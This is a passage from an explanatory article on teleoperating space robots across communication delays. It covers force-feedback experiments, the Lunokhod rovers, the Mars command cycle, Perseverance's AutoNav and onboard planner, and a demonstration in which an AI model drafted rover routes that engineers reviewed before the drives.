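Even so, the equipment could not provide as much damping as the stability condition required. The satellite's controller did not allow the right kind of damper, and the joystick could not produce enough damping to compensate. The experiment therefore ran without passivity's guarantee of stability. Imaida and colleagues instead simulated the planned tasks and found that the system would become unstable only if the operator's hand behaved like a mass of more than one kilogram, which they considered unrealistic. The check was reasonable, but they admitted that it did not cover every combination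 of operator and surface.

The operator had four tasks. The first was to press down on a surface with a set force. The second was to trace a wavy slope for 150 millimetres and back while pressing with 5 newtons, then say which of three starting points the arm had used. The third was to slide a peg 18 millimetres wide across a surface to find a hole with 0.4 millimetres of clearance, then push the peg in. The fourth was to move a sliding handle without knowing which way it could slide.

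| Task | With force feedback | With the force graph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing | Reached the target force faster and more accurately | Slower and less accurate |
| Tracing the slope | Faster, with a steadier force; the shape was clear after a small movement | The arm sometimes lost contact; the team had to shorten the path to 130 mm |
| Peg in hole | The operator recognized the entrance accurately but noticed the bottom 15 to 18 s late | Smaller sideways forces; the operator noticed the bottom 5 s late |
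| Sliding handle | All three operators finished, including a novice | The operator got only about halfway in the time allowed |

The operators had been asked to trace the slope in three minutes if possible, and four at most. At 2 millimetres a second, the 300-millimetre round trip takes two and a half minutes without pauses, so a run with force feedback that met the limit left little time to stop and wait.

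In the peg task, delayed force feedback helped when the peg dropped into a hole, because the operator could easily feel the change in shape. It didn't help when the peg reached the bottom, because the soft virtual spring had to stretch before the operator felt much resistance, and the graph showed the contact sooner. Force feedback also failed to reduce the sideways forces, which surprised the team. They concluded that operators who could feel the hole leaned on its walls for guidance, while those who couldn't took more care to stay in the middle.

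### What the experiment settles

The experiment disproves the claim that force feedback is impossible at such a delay. People who could not see the arm felt their way around with it and finished tasks they could not finish from the graph. Imaida and colleagues conclude that the longest workable delay depends on the difficulty of the task, which seems right. The speed limit probably helped too, because at 10 centimetres a second the arm would have travelled 70 centimetres before the operator felt anything.

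The comparison is weaker evidence on whether force feedback is the best choice. The graph used as the alternative was noisy, and it might have worked better if the team had smoothed it, as they later thought they should have. The team did not test live guidance from a predictive display, or an arm that followed a surface by itself. One practised operator did most of the trials, and two others did a few. The claim that every task was possible without any visual information also needs a small qualification, because the operators who traced the slope with force feedback always had the graph as well, although they said they paid more attention to the feel.

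Imaida and colleagues emphasized that most of the delay of 6 to 7 seconds came from computer networks on the ground. They thought engineers could cut it to one or two seconds, even through a relay, and wanted designers to decide how much delay a task could tolerate before building a link to match. They did not claim that force feedback was practical at 6 to 7 seconds.

DLR applied similar reasoning to ROKVISS, its arm outside the space station, which operators controlled over a direct link. In *Development and Applications of Space Robotic Manipulation Technology at DLR*, Grunwald, Brunner and colleagues report around 500 successful tests over five and a half years. When the station was out of contact with the ground, an onboard computer ran the experiments automatically and stored the results.

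### Sheridan's judgement

Sheridan thought space programmes had been too timid. In his 1993 review, he wrote that they had mostly dealt with the delay by not trying to control robots from the ground. He suggested that the United States might have got further, at lower cost, if it had committed to ground control.

He advised matching the method to the stage of the job. A predictive display works well while the arm is moving freely. Once the arm touches something, it should control its stiffness locally, perhaps with wave variables as well. Supervisory control suits tasks that are predictable enough to describe in advance. ROTEX combined much of this in one system the same year the review came out.

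It is harder to say whether ground control would have saved money. ROTEX and ETS-VII were experiments with prepared tasks, and ROTEX worked inside a laboratory with astronauts close by. They support Sheridan's view that the delay was a weaker excuse than people had assumed, but they don't show that a ground crew could have done an astronaut's repair work. According to Hambuchen and colleagues, astronauts used move-and-wait to shift heavy loads with the Shuttle and space station arms, even though they had no delay. At that pace, the delay would have put ground operators at less of a disadvantage than one might think.

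### Moving the supervisor closer

The astronaut who controlled ROTEX from inside Columbia did not need a predictive display, because there was no long communications link to delay the signals. Keeping the operator near the robot could also work at Mars, where people in orbit could direct robots on the surface without waiting for signals from Earth and without the cost and danger of landing.

Surface Avatar, a project of DLR and the European Space Agency, tests this arrangement with Earth in place of Mars. Astronauts on the International Space Station command robots on a mock planetary surface at Oberpfaffenhofen. As they work, they can switch between controlling a robot's arm directly, through a hand controller with force feedback, and choosing a task on a screen for the robot to do on its own. The sessions began in 2022, and in July 2025 the NASA astronaut Jonny Kim directed a team of robots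 that included DLR's humanoid Rollin' Justin.

Switching between levels of control matters most when one person controls several robots. Steering an arm by hand takes all of a person's attention, so the other robots must wait or work on their own. An astronaut can leave routine driving and fetching to the robots and take over by hand when none of them recognizes an object.

From a low orbit around Mars, a signal would reach a robot directly below and return in milliseconds, instead of the minutes it takes from Earth. The rehearsals have a longer delay than this because their link goes through a geostationary relay. But a low orbit would limit contact to short passes, as it did for ROKVISS. A spacecraft about 17,000 kilometres up would match the planet's rotation and stay above the same robot all day. Its signals would take about 0.11 seconds to make the round trip, which is short enough for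 steering by eye but too long for the crispest force feedback.

Moving people closer to the robots reduces the need for onboard autonomy but does not remove it. Someone would still have to fly there, and astronauts' working hours are limited. Robots that could do nothing without their supervisor would stand idle whenever the crew slept.

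## Driving on the Moon from Earth

The Moon is close enough for people on Earth to steer a machine there by hand, and Soviet crews did so with two rovers. Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 and covered about 10.5 kilometres in almost 11 months. Lunokhod 2 landed in January 1973 and covered about 37 kilometres in four months. Both had eight wheels and a hinged lid with solar cells on the inside. Lunokhod 1 was 2.2 metres long and weighed 756 kilograms. At the Moon's round-trip delay of about 2.6 seconds, operators of robotic arms in laboratories resort to move-and-wait, but the Lunokhod drivers learned to keep driving as long as they saw no clear hazard.

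### Five people to a rover

In *Lunokhod-1 Soviet Lunar Surface Vehicle*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, Kassel (1971) pieced together the crew's methods from Soviet publications. The driver worked a control lever. A navigator calculated the rover's position and recommended a course, an antenna operator kept the main antenna aimed so that the pictures came through well, and an engineer monitored the rover's condition. The crew chief sat behind the driver and made the operational decisions. Two such crews alternated every two hours, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Other Moon Landings*. Sessions averaged just under five hours and could last ten.

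Two converging lines on the driver's screen marked where the wheels would go, and cross-lines helped the driver judge the size of obstacles. The engineer read measurements out over a loudspeaker, and on difficult ground kept repeating the rover's tilt, so that the driver could keep looking at the picture. Drivers also constantly reported what they saw and planned to do. Vyacheslav Dovgan, one of the two drivers, gave Smithsonian magazine an example: a stone five metres away and 20 degrees to the left, a crater nine metres across straight ahead, and a decision to turn 60 degrees left to avoid both. The crew chief could challenge the plan or press a button to stop the rover.

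The driver had only five movement commands and one stop command. Some movements had preset limits, such as a straight run for a fixed time or a turn of 20 degrees. When the driver ordered a stop, the word "stop" appeared on the display, and it appeared again once the rover had stopped.

The rover also stopped by itself if it tilted too far, if its wheel motors were working too hard, or if a set time had passed since the last command. EBSCO's *Soviet Rover Lunokhod 1 Lands on the Moon* puts the tilt limit at 45 degrees. These cut-offs worked without a link to Earth, but they responded only once the rover was already in trouble, so people on Earth had to spot craters in advance.

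### How far the rover moved before anyone could react

The Soviet accounts that Kassel read never stated the rover's speed, so he worked it out. In one account, the driver had 6 to 7 metres of clear ground and was not to drive for more than 27 seconds. Covering 7 metres in that time requires a speed of 0.93 kilometres an hour, and covering 6 metres requires 0.8, which matches the lower of the two speeds given in Smithsonian magazine. The higher speed was about twice as fast, and Kassel found that drivers seldom used it.

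Soviet engineers allowed five seconds for a response from Earth to take effect after an event on the Moon. Signal travel took 2.6 seconds, and the rest was for human reaction. At 0.93 kilometres an hour, or 26 centimetres a second, the rover would cover 1.3 metres in that time.

But the driver was watching a series of still pictures. Lunokhod 1 sent one every 3 to 20 seconds according to Kassel, or every 7 to 20 according to Smithsonian magazine. A rock that comes into view just after one picture doesn't show up until the next, so in the worst case

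distance = speed × (response time + time between pictures)

| Time between pictures | Total time to react | At 0.93 km/h | At 1.9 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 5 s | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |
| 3 s | 8 s | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| 7 s | 12 s | 3.1 m | 6.3 m |
| 20 s | 25 s | 6.5 m | 13 m |

With pictures 20 seconds apart, the signal's travel time is only about a tenth of the total delay. The real distances may have been longer than those in the table, which were calculated as if each picture arrived all at once.

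Kassel thought the lower speed was reasonable, assuming the rover could safely travel one metre uncontrolled. With a five-second response, that allows 0.7 kilometres an hour. But he left out the wait for a picture, and adding 20 seconds for that lowers the limit to 0.14 kilometres an hour. The driver therefore had to decide in advance that the next few metres were clear and then drive them, rather than rely on reacting in time. This is closer to move-and-wait than it first appears. He also had to drive partly from memory, because the cameras couldn't see roughly the first metre of ground in front of the rover.

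The rover stood still most of the time. On the best of its first six lunar days, in March 1971, it covered 2,004 metres. Driving that distance at the lower speed takes a little over two hours, and an average lunar day had about 90 hours of sessions. The remaining time went on soil tests, panoramic pictures, choosing a route and other tasks, so a faster rover would hardly have got further.

Better pictures seem to have helped a lot more. Lunokhod 2 sent one every three seconds and covered about nine times as much ground per month as Lunokhod 1, with the same signal delay. The cameras don't explain the whole increase, because the crews had more experience by then and were also driving faster to make up for equipment they expected to wear out sooner. Even so, the signal delay can't have been what kept Lunokhod 1 so slow.

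Astronauts driving on the Moon still did far better. The Apollo rover could reach 18 kilometres an hour, according to the American Astronomical Society's *This Month in Astronomical History* (2022). The Apollo 17 crew drove 35.9 kilometres in three outings, almost as far as Lunokhod 2 went in four months. They had no delay, but they could also see the terrain directly and feel the ground under the wheels.

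### What went wrong

The clearest case of delay making things worse came on 11 February 1973, when the crew of Lunokhod 2 saw a crater ahead and sent a stop command. The pictures kept shifting, so the rover was still moving. It halted only after they had repeated the command three times. Smithsonian magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop*, which draws on a declassified report by the rover's communications team, traces the problem to a signal scrambler in the radio system. The delay made the crew slower to discover the fault, though it didn't cause it. If they needed eight seconds to see that each command had failed, three failures would have let the rover travel another 6 metres at the lower speed, or more than 12 at the higher one.

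The accident that probably ended the mission happened on 9 May. The sun was behind the rover, so every shadow was hidden behind the object that cast it, and the ground ahead looked smooth. The rover drove into a crater about five metres across. Alexander Basilevsky, a geologist who worked with the crews, thought they should have stopped, closed the lid and taken a panorama to see where they were. Instead they started driving out with the lid open, and it scooped up soil from the crater wall. The current from the solar cells dropped at once. The rover was out within an hour, but when the crew later closed the lid, the soil fell onto the radiator that removed excess heat, and Lunokhod 2 then overheated.

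The dates in this account conflict. In Basilevsky's version, the crew closed the lid for the lunar night and the rover overheated the next lunar day, but the communications team recorded an internal temperature of 47 °C and lost contact on 10 May. A two-week night doesn't fit between 9 and 10 May, so either one of the dates is wrong or the crew closed the lid for a shorter period. In its declassified report, the team also stresses that the transmitters were well past their guaranteed life, which suggests that the radio failed instead. A communications team would naturally point this out, and both explanations could be partly right, since heat is bad for old electronics. The soil on the radiator still seems more likely to be the main cause, because worn-out transmitters wouldn't explain the temperature.

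Poor images were mostly to blame for the accident itself. A driver who received the same picture with no delay would still have seen smooth ground. The crews knew about the danger, since they stopped driving for three days around each lunar noon, when there were no shadows to reveal the craters. In training, too, dangerous situations had come mainly from misjudging the size and distance of obstacles. The communications team later recommended mounting the cameras at least six feet up (Lunokhod 1's were at about waist height) and letting them turn independently of the rover.

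The terrain made the mistake serious, but the rover could have survived it if the crew hadn't rushed. Even with the delay, an hour allows hundreds of exchanges with the Moon, so the crew had plenty of time to stop and look around. The delay may have played a small part at the crater's edge, where a driver sitting in the rover would have felt it tip and could have braked sooner.

### Why direct driving was tolerable

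Because lunar rocks don't move, an old picture of them goes out of date only when the rover moves, and the driver can allow for that. For the same reason, Dovgan could rely on his memory of ground the cameras no longer showed.

Filming astronauts was harder. Ed Fendell, who aimed the Apollo rover's television camera from Houston, had to wait 1.8 seconds for a command to reach it and another three for the picture to come back, according to Time's *The Moon*. An astronaut walking at one metre a second would have moved nearly five metres by then. Fendell had to guess where people were going, but a wrong guess only spoiled a shot.

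Lunokhod's low speed kept the reaction distance to a few metres, and stopping was nearly always safe because a parked rover didn't fall over or drift away. It could stay in the sun while people debated the route.

The link also stayed open for hours at a time, because the same side of the Moon always faces Earth. A driver who was unsure could get another picture within seconds. With a 20-minute delay, a rover on Mars moving at the lower speed would travel about 310 metres before even an instant response could reach it, so driving there needs a different method. The chief designer of the spacecraft that carried Lunokhod 1 said at the time that a Mars vehicle would have to find its own way past obstacles, with people on Earth stepping in only in an emergency.

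Ten people shared the driving of one rover, and more specialists supported them by analysing its condition. The crews were so cautious that Lunokhod 1 rarely went within about two metres of a boulder, which frustrated Basilevsky because he wanted to look at the boulders.

### VIPER and the rovers after it

NASA's VIPER is due to search for ice near the Moon's south pole. A team at the Ames Research Center in California will run the mission. El Español's *La base lunar de la NASA, está más cerca* (2026) reports a target of more than 30 kilometres in the first 100 days. That is about 300 metres a day, close to Lunokhod 2's average. Driving that far would take only 20 minutes at Lunokhod 1's lower speed, so there should be plenty of time to stop and look.

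Conditions at the pole are less favourable, though. The sun stays near the horizon, so the lighting that hid the crater from Lunokhod 2's crew will be a risk whenever VIPER drives away from the sun. Some of the craters VIPER is meant to enter get no sunlight at all. Earth is also low in the sky, so hills and crater walls can block the radio link.

VIPER's launch is uncertain too. NASA cancelled the mission in July 2024, when the rover was built and in final testing, but later reversed the decision, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* (2026) recounts. According to NASA, the rover was complete and undergoing its final tests in Houston in October 2026. It is supposed to fly in late 2027 on the second of Blue Origin's Blue Moon cargo landers, but the first has yet to fly, and the company's New Glenn rocket has been grounded since one exploded on its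 pad in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* gives 22 January 2027 as a provisional date for the rocket's return. Under the 2025 contract, NASA would review the first lander's flight before deciding whether to have Blue Origin deliver VIPER, which leaves little room for another delay because the 100-day mission needs a landing by late 2027.

NASA also plans to have two crew vehicles on the Moon by 2028 and to operate them from Earth until astronauts arrive. They are meant to cover up to 6 kilometres a day, which would take six and a half hours of non-stop driving at Lunokhod 1's lower speed. At 5 kilometres an hour, a vehicle would travel about 7 metres before anyone on Earth could stop it, even with continuous video and a five-second response. Autonomous driving would make sense at that speed, and El Español reports that the vehicles will have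 it.

A short delay doesn't require operators to drive a rover directly. In November 2026 NASA announced that it was going ahead with PROMISE, a nuclear-powered lunar rover that JPL will build from spare parts and test models of its Mars rovers and operate using methods developed for Mars. NASA aims to launch it in late 2028. Its stated reason for this approach, that proven hardware, software and ways of working save money and time, is unrelated to the communication delay.

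### Picking up rocks by looking at them

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of working a rover's arm once the rover has reached an interesting rock. Sixteen people aged 21 to 29 tried both in virtual reality. With manual control, they steered a simulated arm using a game controller. With gaze-assisted control, they looked at a rock, the system highlighted it, and they pressed a button to confirm. The arm then picked up the rock by itself, and they chose where to put it in the same way. The button keeps the arm from grabbing things that people look at but don't want it to pick up.

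Each person moved three rocks under each of 12 conditions, which combined the two control methods with two target sizes and three levels of distraction. The target was either a platform 30 centimetres square or a 10-centimetre square on it. People worked with no distraction, with a radio check to acknowledge, or with low-oxygen and high-temperature alarms that each required a different button.

| Result | Manual | Gaze-assisted |
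|---|---|---|
| Average time per rock | 47.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Time spent grasping | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Time spent placing | 19.9 s | 11.8 s |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Average error, large target | 7.5 cm | 6.3 cm |
| Average error, small target | 2.4 cm | 4.1 cm |
| Successful placements, small target | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

Every placement on the large target succeeded with both methods. Distraction slowed people less on average when they used their gaze, and they answered the alarms about as quickly and accurately with either method. Manual control was more accurate on the small target, probably because people could make small corrections until they let go of the rock.

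The time saving is large, but the timing rules seem to have favoured the gaze method. Timing started at the operator's first movement in manual control, but only after the arm had reached its waiting position in gaze-assisted control, so the trip back for the next rock counted in manual control but apparently not in gaze-assisted control. The arm travelled only about 60 centimetres, so this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 seconds. A bigger limitation is that the simulator supplied the exact position of each rock, which a real arm would have to work out from its cameras.

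He and colleagues intended their gaze method for astronauts on the Moon and did not test it with a communication delay. The method needs two confirmations per rock, so a 2.6-second delay might add five or six seconds per rock for an operator on Earth. Under manual control, the operator would have to wait after every small correction, and Black's experiments at MIT suggest that the delay would affect fine positioning most. The manual operators did better on the small target, but achieving the same result from Earth would take much longer. An arm that used cameras or touch to correct its own final approach might work better.

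## Mars rovers and the daily command cycle

Mars rover teams send instructions in batches, usually once a day or less. The rover carries them out alone, and the team learns the results afterwards. A driver who is unsure of the ground ahead may therefore have to wait until the next day for another picture, whereas a Lunokhod driver could get one in a few seconds. The signal's travel time is only a small part of the Mars driver's wait.

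### One Martian day

Mars turns once in about 24 hours and 40 minutes, a period that rover teams call a sol. A full command cycle goes roughly like this:

1. In the Martian afternoon, the rover sends its results to an orbiter passing overhead, which relays them to Earth.
2. Engineers check where the rover ended up, whether anything stopped early and how much energy is left, while scientists look at the new pictures.
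3. Together they choose activities for the next sol that fit the available time, energy and data capacity.
4. Engineers turn these activities into detailed commands and run them through a simulator.
5. The team reviews the whole plan and locks it.
6. In the Martian morning, a controller sends the commands through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas.
7. The rover works through the commands and reports back when the orbiters pass.

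In *Mars Operations*, Lakdawalla contrasts this with a spacecraft in orbit, whose path is so predictable that scientists can plan observations months ahead. A rover team can list long-term goals, but it can't plan the next sol until it knows the rover's condition and surroundings. Thomas, Laubach and colleagues (2019), in *MSL relay coordination and tactical planning*, call this information "decisional data". Modern rovers return more than 99 per cent of their data through orbiters, so a badly timed orbiter pass can delay the whole cycle.

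*Working Mars Time*, from the US Geological Survey, describes a team that starts work at 16:00 on the Martian clock, assesses the data through the Martian night and has a plan ready by 08:00. This work takes more than 16 hours, while the signal's round trip takes 44 minutes at most. If someone spots a mistake in the afternoon's data, the team normally sends the correction with the next morning's commands.

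The planners of Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed in 2004, tried to keep this turnaround short by separating urgent work from the rest. *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* describes "tactical" steps, which had to keep up with the Martian clock, and "strategic" ones, which people could do more slowly. The mission plan for NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, required a five-hour planning timeline from the start. NASA JPL engineers complained that even this timeline had "negative margin". Kivrak, a University of Florida student who documented planning meetings, describes a day that lasted about six hours from the start of planning to the final notes.

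Faster planning helps only if the team can send the plan in an earlier communication window, because a plan finished at midnight on Mars still has to wait until morning.

Working hours on Earth add to the delay. A Martian day is about 39 minutes longer than an Earth day, so after 18 days a team on Mars time has swapped day for night. This schedule is exhausting, and teams eventually return to ordinary hours. Data then sometimes arrive after everyone has gone home, so the team has to plan several sols at once. When Spirit and Opportunity's planners did this, the rover could drive only once in each plan and spent the other sols making observations from where it stood. *Calculation of Operations Efficiency Factors for Mars Surface Missions* (2014) separates sols that need people to make a decision based on earlier results from sols that can go ahead without one.

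According to Chien (2025) in *Trusted AI on Mars*, Perseverance carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols from October 2023 to September 2025, an average of 1.7 sols, or about 42 hours, per plan. An instantaneous radio link would hardly shorten that interval, but an extra contact at the right time of day, with people on shift to use it, could save a whole sol.

### How a rover finds its way

On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest drive any Mars rover had made in one sol. Landymore (2025), in *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*, reports that it took 4 hours and 24 minutes. If people had needed to approve every six metres, the drive would have required 69 approvals and, with a 20-minute round-trip signal time, 23 hours of waiting for signals alone. With one approval per sol, it would have taken more than two months.

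Perseverance instead used its self-driving software, AutoNav, which repeats these steps:

1. Two cameras mounted side by side photograph the ground ahead.
2. The software matches features in the two pictures, works out how far away they are, and builds a three-dimensional map.
3. It compares about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness.
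4. It runs a slower check on a handful of the best paths to see whether the rover would clear the ground.
5. The rover starts along a path that passes, taking new pictures and working out the next stretch while its wheels turn.
6. A separate check measures how far the rover has really moved.
7. If the rover tilts or slips too much, or the software finds no safe path, it stops and reports a fault.

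The distance calculation in step 2 relies on the fact that a nearby rock shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one:

distance = separation of the cameras × focal length ÷ shift

If a rover's two cameras were, for illustration, 40 centimetres apart with a focal length equal to 1,000 pixels, a rock five metres away would shift by 80 pixels between their images, and one 20 metres away by 20. Measuring the shift one pixel too small would put the nearer rock about 6 centimetres too far away and the other more than a metre too far, so it makes sense to plan in detail only a few metres ahead and keep taking pictures.

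The numbers in steps 3 and 4 come from Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), which explains that limited computing power shaped the method. Perseverance's main processor is the same type as Curiosity's. Roughly ranking 1,700 paths takes little computing power, but checking each one for collisions would take far too long, so the software does most of its computing where the terrain is difficult.

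Step 6 uses visual odometry, which compares pictures taken before and after a movement. Wheel turns are a poor measure of progress on loose ground, where a wheel can spin without moving the rover. The software calculates slip as

slip = 1 − distance moved ÷ distance the wheels turned

If the wheels turn far enough to cover one metre but the pictures show the rover moved only 40 centimetres, the slip is 60 per cent. The collision check also allows for some sliding by enlarging the boxes that represent the wheels, so a path close to a rock has to remain safe if the rover drifts a little, according to a paper quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*.

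As in McCandlish's hole-finding routine, the rover makes its corrections without using the link and decides when to stop. When a rover stops because it can't find a safe path, its operators see this the next day, according to *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars*.

### Who checks the route

People can set how freely the rover may respond to what its cameras show. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance Perseverance had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025:

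| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth, whatever its terrain map shows | 9.9 km | 23% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth, but stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% |
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards and areas that planners have ruled out | 31.9 km | 75% |

Unguarded driving suits ground that people have already examined in the rover's pictures. They choose the path, simulate it and send it, so the route is only as safe as their reading of the pictures. In the avoidance mode, people choose waypoints for the rover and can draw "keep-out zones" it must not enter, while the software chooses the path between waypoints.

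Planners can also send the rover to a goal beyond the ground they have examined closely. Nobody can check the path in advance, because the rover chooses it while driving. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes a 2022 drive across the crater floor in which the rover covered 699.9 metres over three sols without people reviewing its progress. Even a drive like this isn't entirely goal-only, since people still use orbital images to choose the general route and rule out areas.

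The table doesn't seem to fit the widely quoted claim that Perseverance has done about 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, probably because people count different things. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, gave an earlier figure, writing that AutoNav had been used to "evaluate" 88 per cent of the distance. The rover can map the terrain while following a path sent from Earth, and it seems to have done about 15 per cent of its driving this way. The software therefore assessed about 90 per cent of the route but could choose its own way around hazards on about 75 per cent.

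Some of this mapping happens at the start of a drive. According to NASA, when Perseverance drove 175 metres on 12 September 2021, it covered the first eight metres to build a map, then used AutoNav for the remaining 167.

### From Sojourner to Perseverance

NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, had only a simple form of hazard detection. Gizmodo's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Sets New Speed Records on Mars* (2023) reports that it had to stop every 13 centimetres to reassess the ground, while Spirit and Opportunity could go half a metre. Later progress was mostly in how much of the driving the software could take on:

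| Rover | Landed | Distance driven | Share of driving that used AutoNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | about 0.1 km | no comparable system |
| Spirit | 2004 | 7.7 km | about 5% for the twins together |
| Opportunity | 2004 | 45.16 km | about 5% for the twins together |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 38.07 km by October 2026 | 6.2% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 45.22 km by 11 October 2026 | about 90% |

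Most of the distances are from Fakti.bg's *NASA's Perseverance rover sets record for distance traveled on another planet*. The shares for Spirit and Opportunity and for Perseverance are from Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026), and Curiosity's is from Robotics Center. The share for Spirit and Opportunity fits the 2.4 kilometres given for Opportunity in Verma and colleagues' paper, which is 5.3 per cent of that rover's total. In its first Martian year, or 687 Earth days, Perseverance drove 15.6 kilometres using AutoNav, more than six times as far as Opportunity drove with it in 14 years.

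Avoiding hazards on their own made older rovers slow. According to The Robot Report, Curiosity drives about 20 metres an hour with AutoNav, while Perseverance can reach 120. Perseverance has a second computer with a chip for processing images, so it can keep driving while it plans its route. It has averaged 93 metres an hour when avoiding hazards itself and 82 when following a path sent from Earth. The team may use paths from Earth where driving is harder, so the difference doesn't show that avoiding hazards makes a rover faster. But planners no longer have to give up much speed to let the rover steer.

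Curiosity is a fairer comparison for Perseverance's speed than Opportunity, because Curiosity and Perseverance are both nuclear-powered and Opportunity ran on solar power. By May 2025 Perseverance had driven as far as Curiosity in about a third of the time. Maimone and colleagues credit both Perseverance's extra computing power and a mission plan that allowed long drives between sampling sites. A rover that stops often to study rocks will cover less ground, even with better software.

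Perseverance's crossing of a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak shows the benefit more directly. It took six driving sols in summer 2023, and Tyler Del Sesto, a deputy lead of the rover's planners, estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes people planning the general route and AutoNav handling the details. The estimate comes from the team that operates the system, but it is plausible because every stretch the rover can't assess on its own may require another command cycle.

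### Choosing rocks and rearranging the day

At the end of a long drive, a rover is among rocks that no scientist has seen up close. The team normally downloads pictures, chooses a target and sends commands the next sol. The AEGIS software (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover start observing sooner. It finds rocks in a wide-angle picture, picks those that best match what scientists have asked for, and points an instrument at them.

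*Towards Camera-LIDAR Fusion-Based Terrain Modelling for Planetary Surfaces* credits Curiosity with pioneering this way of selecting targets on Mars, using a laser and telescopic camera to analyse rocks from a distance. On Perseverance, AEGIS selects targets for a similar instrument, SuperCam. Software can make this decision fairly safely because the instrument never touches the rock. A poor choice wastes some time and energy, but scientists can choose a better target the next sol.

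Perseverance can also rearrange its own schedule. Under the older method, people on Earth gave each activity a fixed time, with generous margins because they couldn't predict exactly how long it would take or how cold the motors would be. If a drive finished 40 minutes early, the rover sat idle until the next activity was due. The onboard planner, in regular use since 5 October 2023, can start that activity early or let the rover sleep to save energy.

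The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends earlier or later than expected. It also schedules heating, because motors and instruments must be warm enough before they can work, and warming them takes longer in the cold early morning. Based on Chien's totals, the planner runs about 16 rounds of scheduling per sol. To save computing time, it never moves an activity it has already placed in the current round. It may therefore miss the best possible schedule, but JPL's engineers could show that the calculation would always finish.

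Verma and colleagues had expected the planner to reduce energy use by up to 20 per cent and to complete some science campaigns in 25 per cent fewer sols. Chien reports a more modest result from use on Mars. People can add "optional" activities that run only if there is energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of these succeeded, and they added about 7.7 per cent to the planned activities. This result doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because it measures something different and leaves out time saved by avoiding sols spent recharging.

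A schedule that changes itself is hard to test because each early finish or failed activity can change the rest of the sol. JPL tested the planner's functions one by one and replayed plans from real sols, then tried it briefly on Mars three times before relying on it. The first version could stretch, shrink or move activities but had to keep them in the same order. Later, the team also let the planner add activities. By September 2025, no fault had forced the team to go back to the old method.

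### Routes drafted by an AI model

In December 2025, JPL tried automating a different part of the cycle, the planning that people do on Earth. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives whose waypoints came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which can interpret images and text.

The model received high-resolution orbital images and slope maps. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then plotted a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

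Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of Perseverance and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the route themselves. Ground-level pictures showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital pictures did, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Anthropic describes the changes as minor.

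The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. NASA published a map of the second drive showing the planned route next to the actual one. AutoNav can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the rover can follow the route without keeping exactly to the planned line.

The two accounts differ on how independent the model was. According to JPL's article, the model used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. Anthropic says the model hadn't seen the ground-level pictures that led the drivers to change the plan. Anthropic's version is more specific and fits a plan based on orbital data. An orbital map that JPL loaded onto Perseverance around the same time had a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, too coarse to show many of the rocks and ripples a driver needs to avoid.

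The drives show that the model could produce a usable draft for at least two routes. Neither account reports a comparison with a person's routes, so it is unclear whether the model's were better or safer. The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, according to Anthropic, which sells the model.

Even if the estimate is right, the rover may not drive sooner, because it still has to wait for the next contact. The team might benefit more. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, or 53 per cent, left the robotic operations team during the period they cover, and that because of budget cuts the team could replace only 40 per cent of those who left. Faster route planning would give the remaining staff more time to review plans or prepare additional drives.

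JPL called the December drives a demonstration. When Perseverance broke Opportunity's distance record in October 2026, RTTNews' *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Sets Record For Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described AutoNav as steering between waypoints that planners on Earth had chosen. The planners may have started using AI drafts by then, but the report doesn't mention any.

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the language model was at about level 4 or 5, because it suggested a route that people had to approve before the rover moved. AutoNav, which is older, is at level 7 or higher when it chooses a path around a rock. It therefore has much more freedom to act, although a language model drafting a route attracts more attention.

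### When the rover gets it wrong

The usual objection to autonomy is that a rover can get into trouble before anyone on Earth can stop it. This happened to Opportunity in April 2005, when it drove into a ripple of soft sand. Its wheels kept turning and dug in while the rover hardly moved. Engineers rehearsed the escape with a test rover in a sandbox on Earth, and it took them more than five weeks to get Opportunity out.

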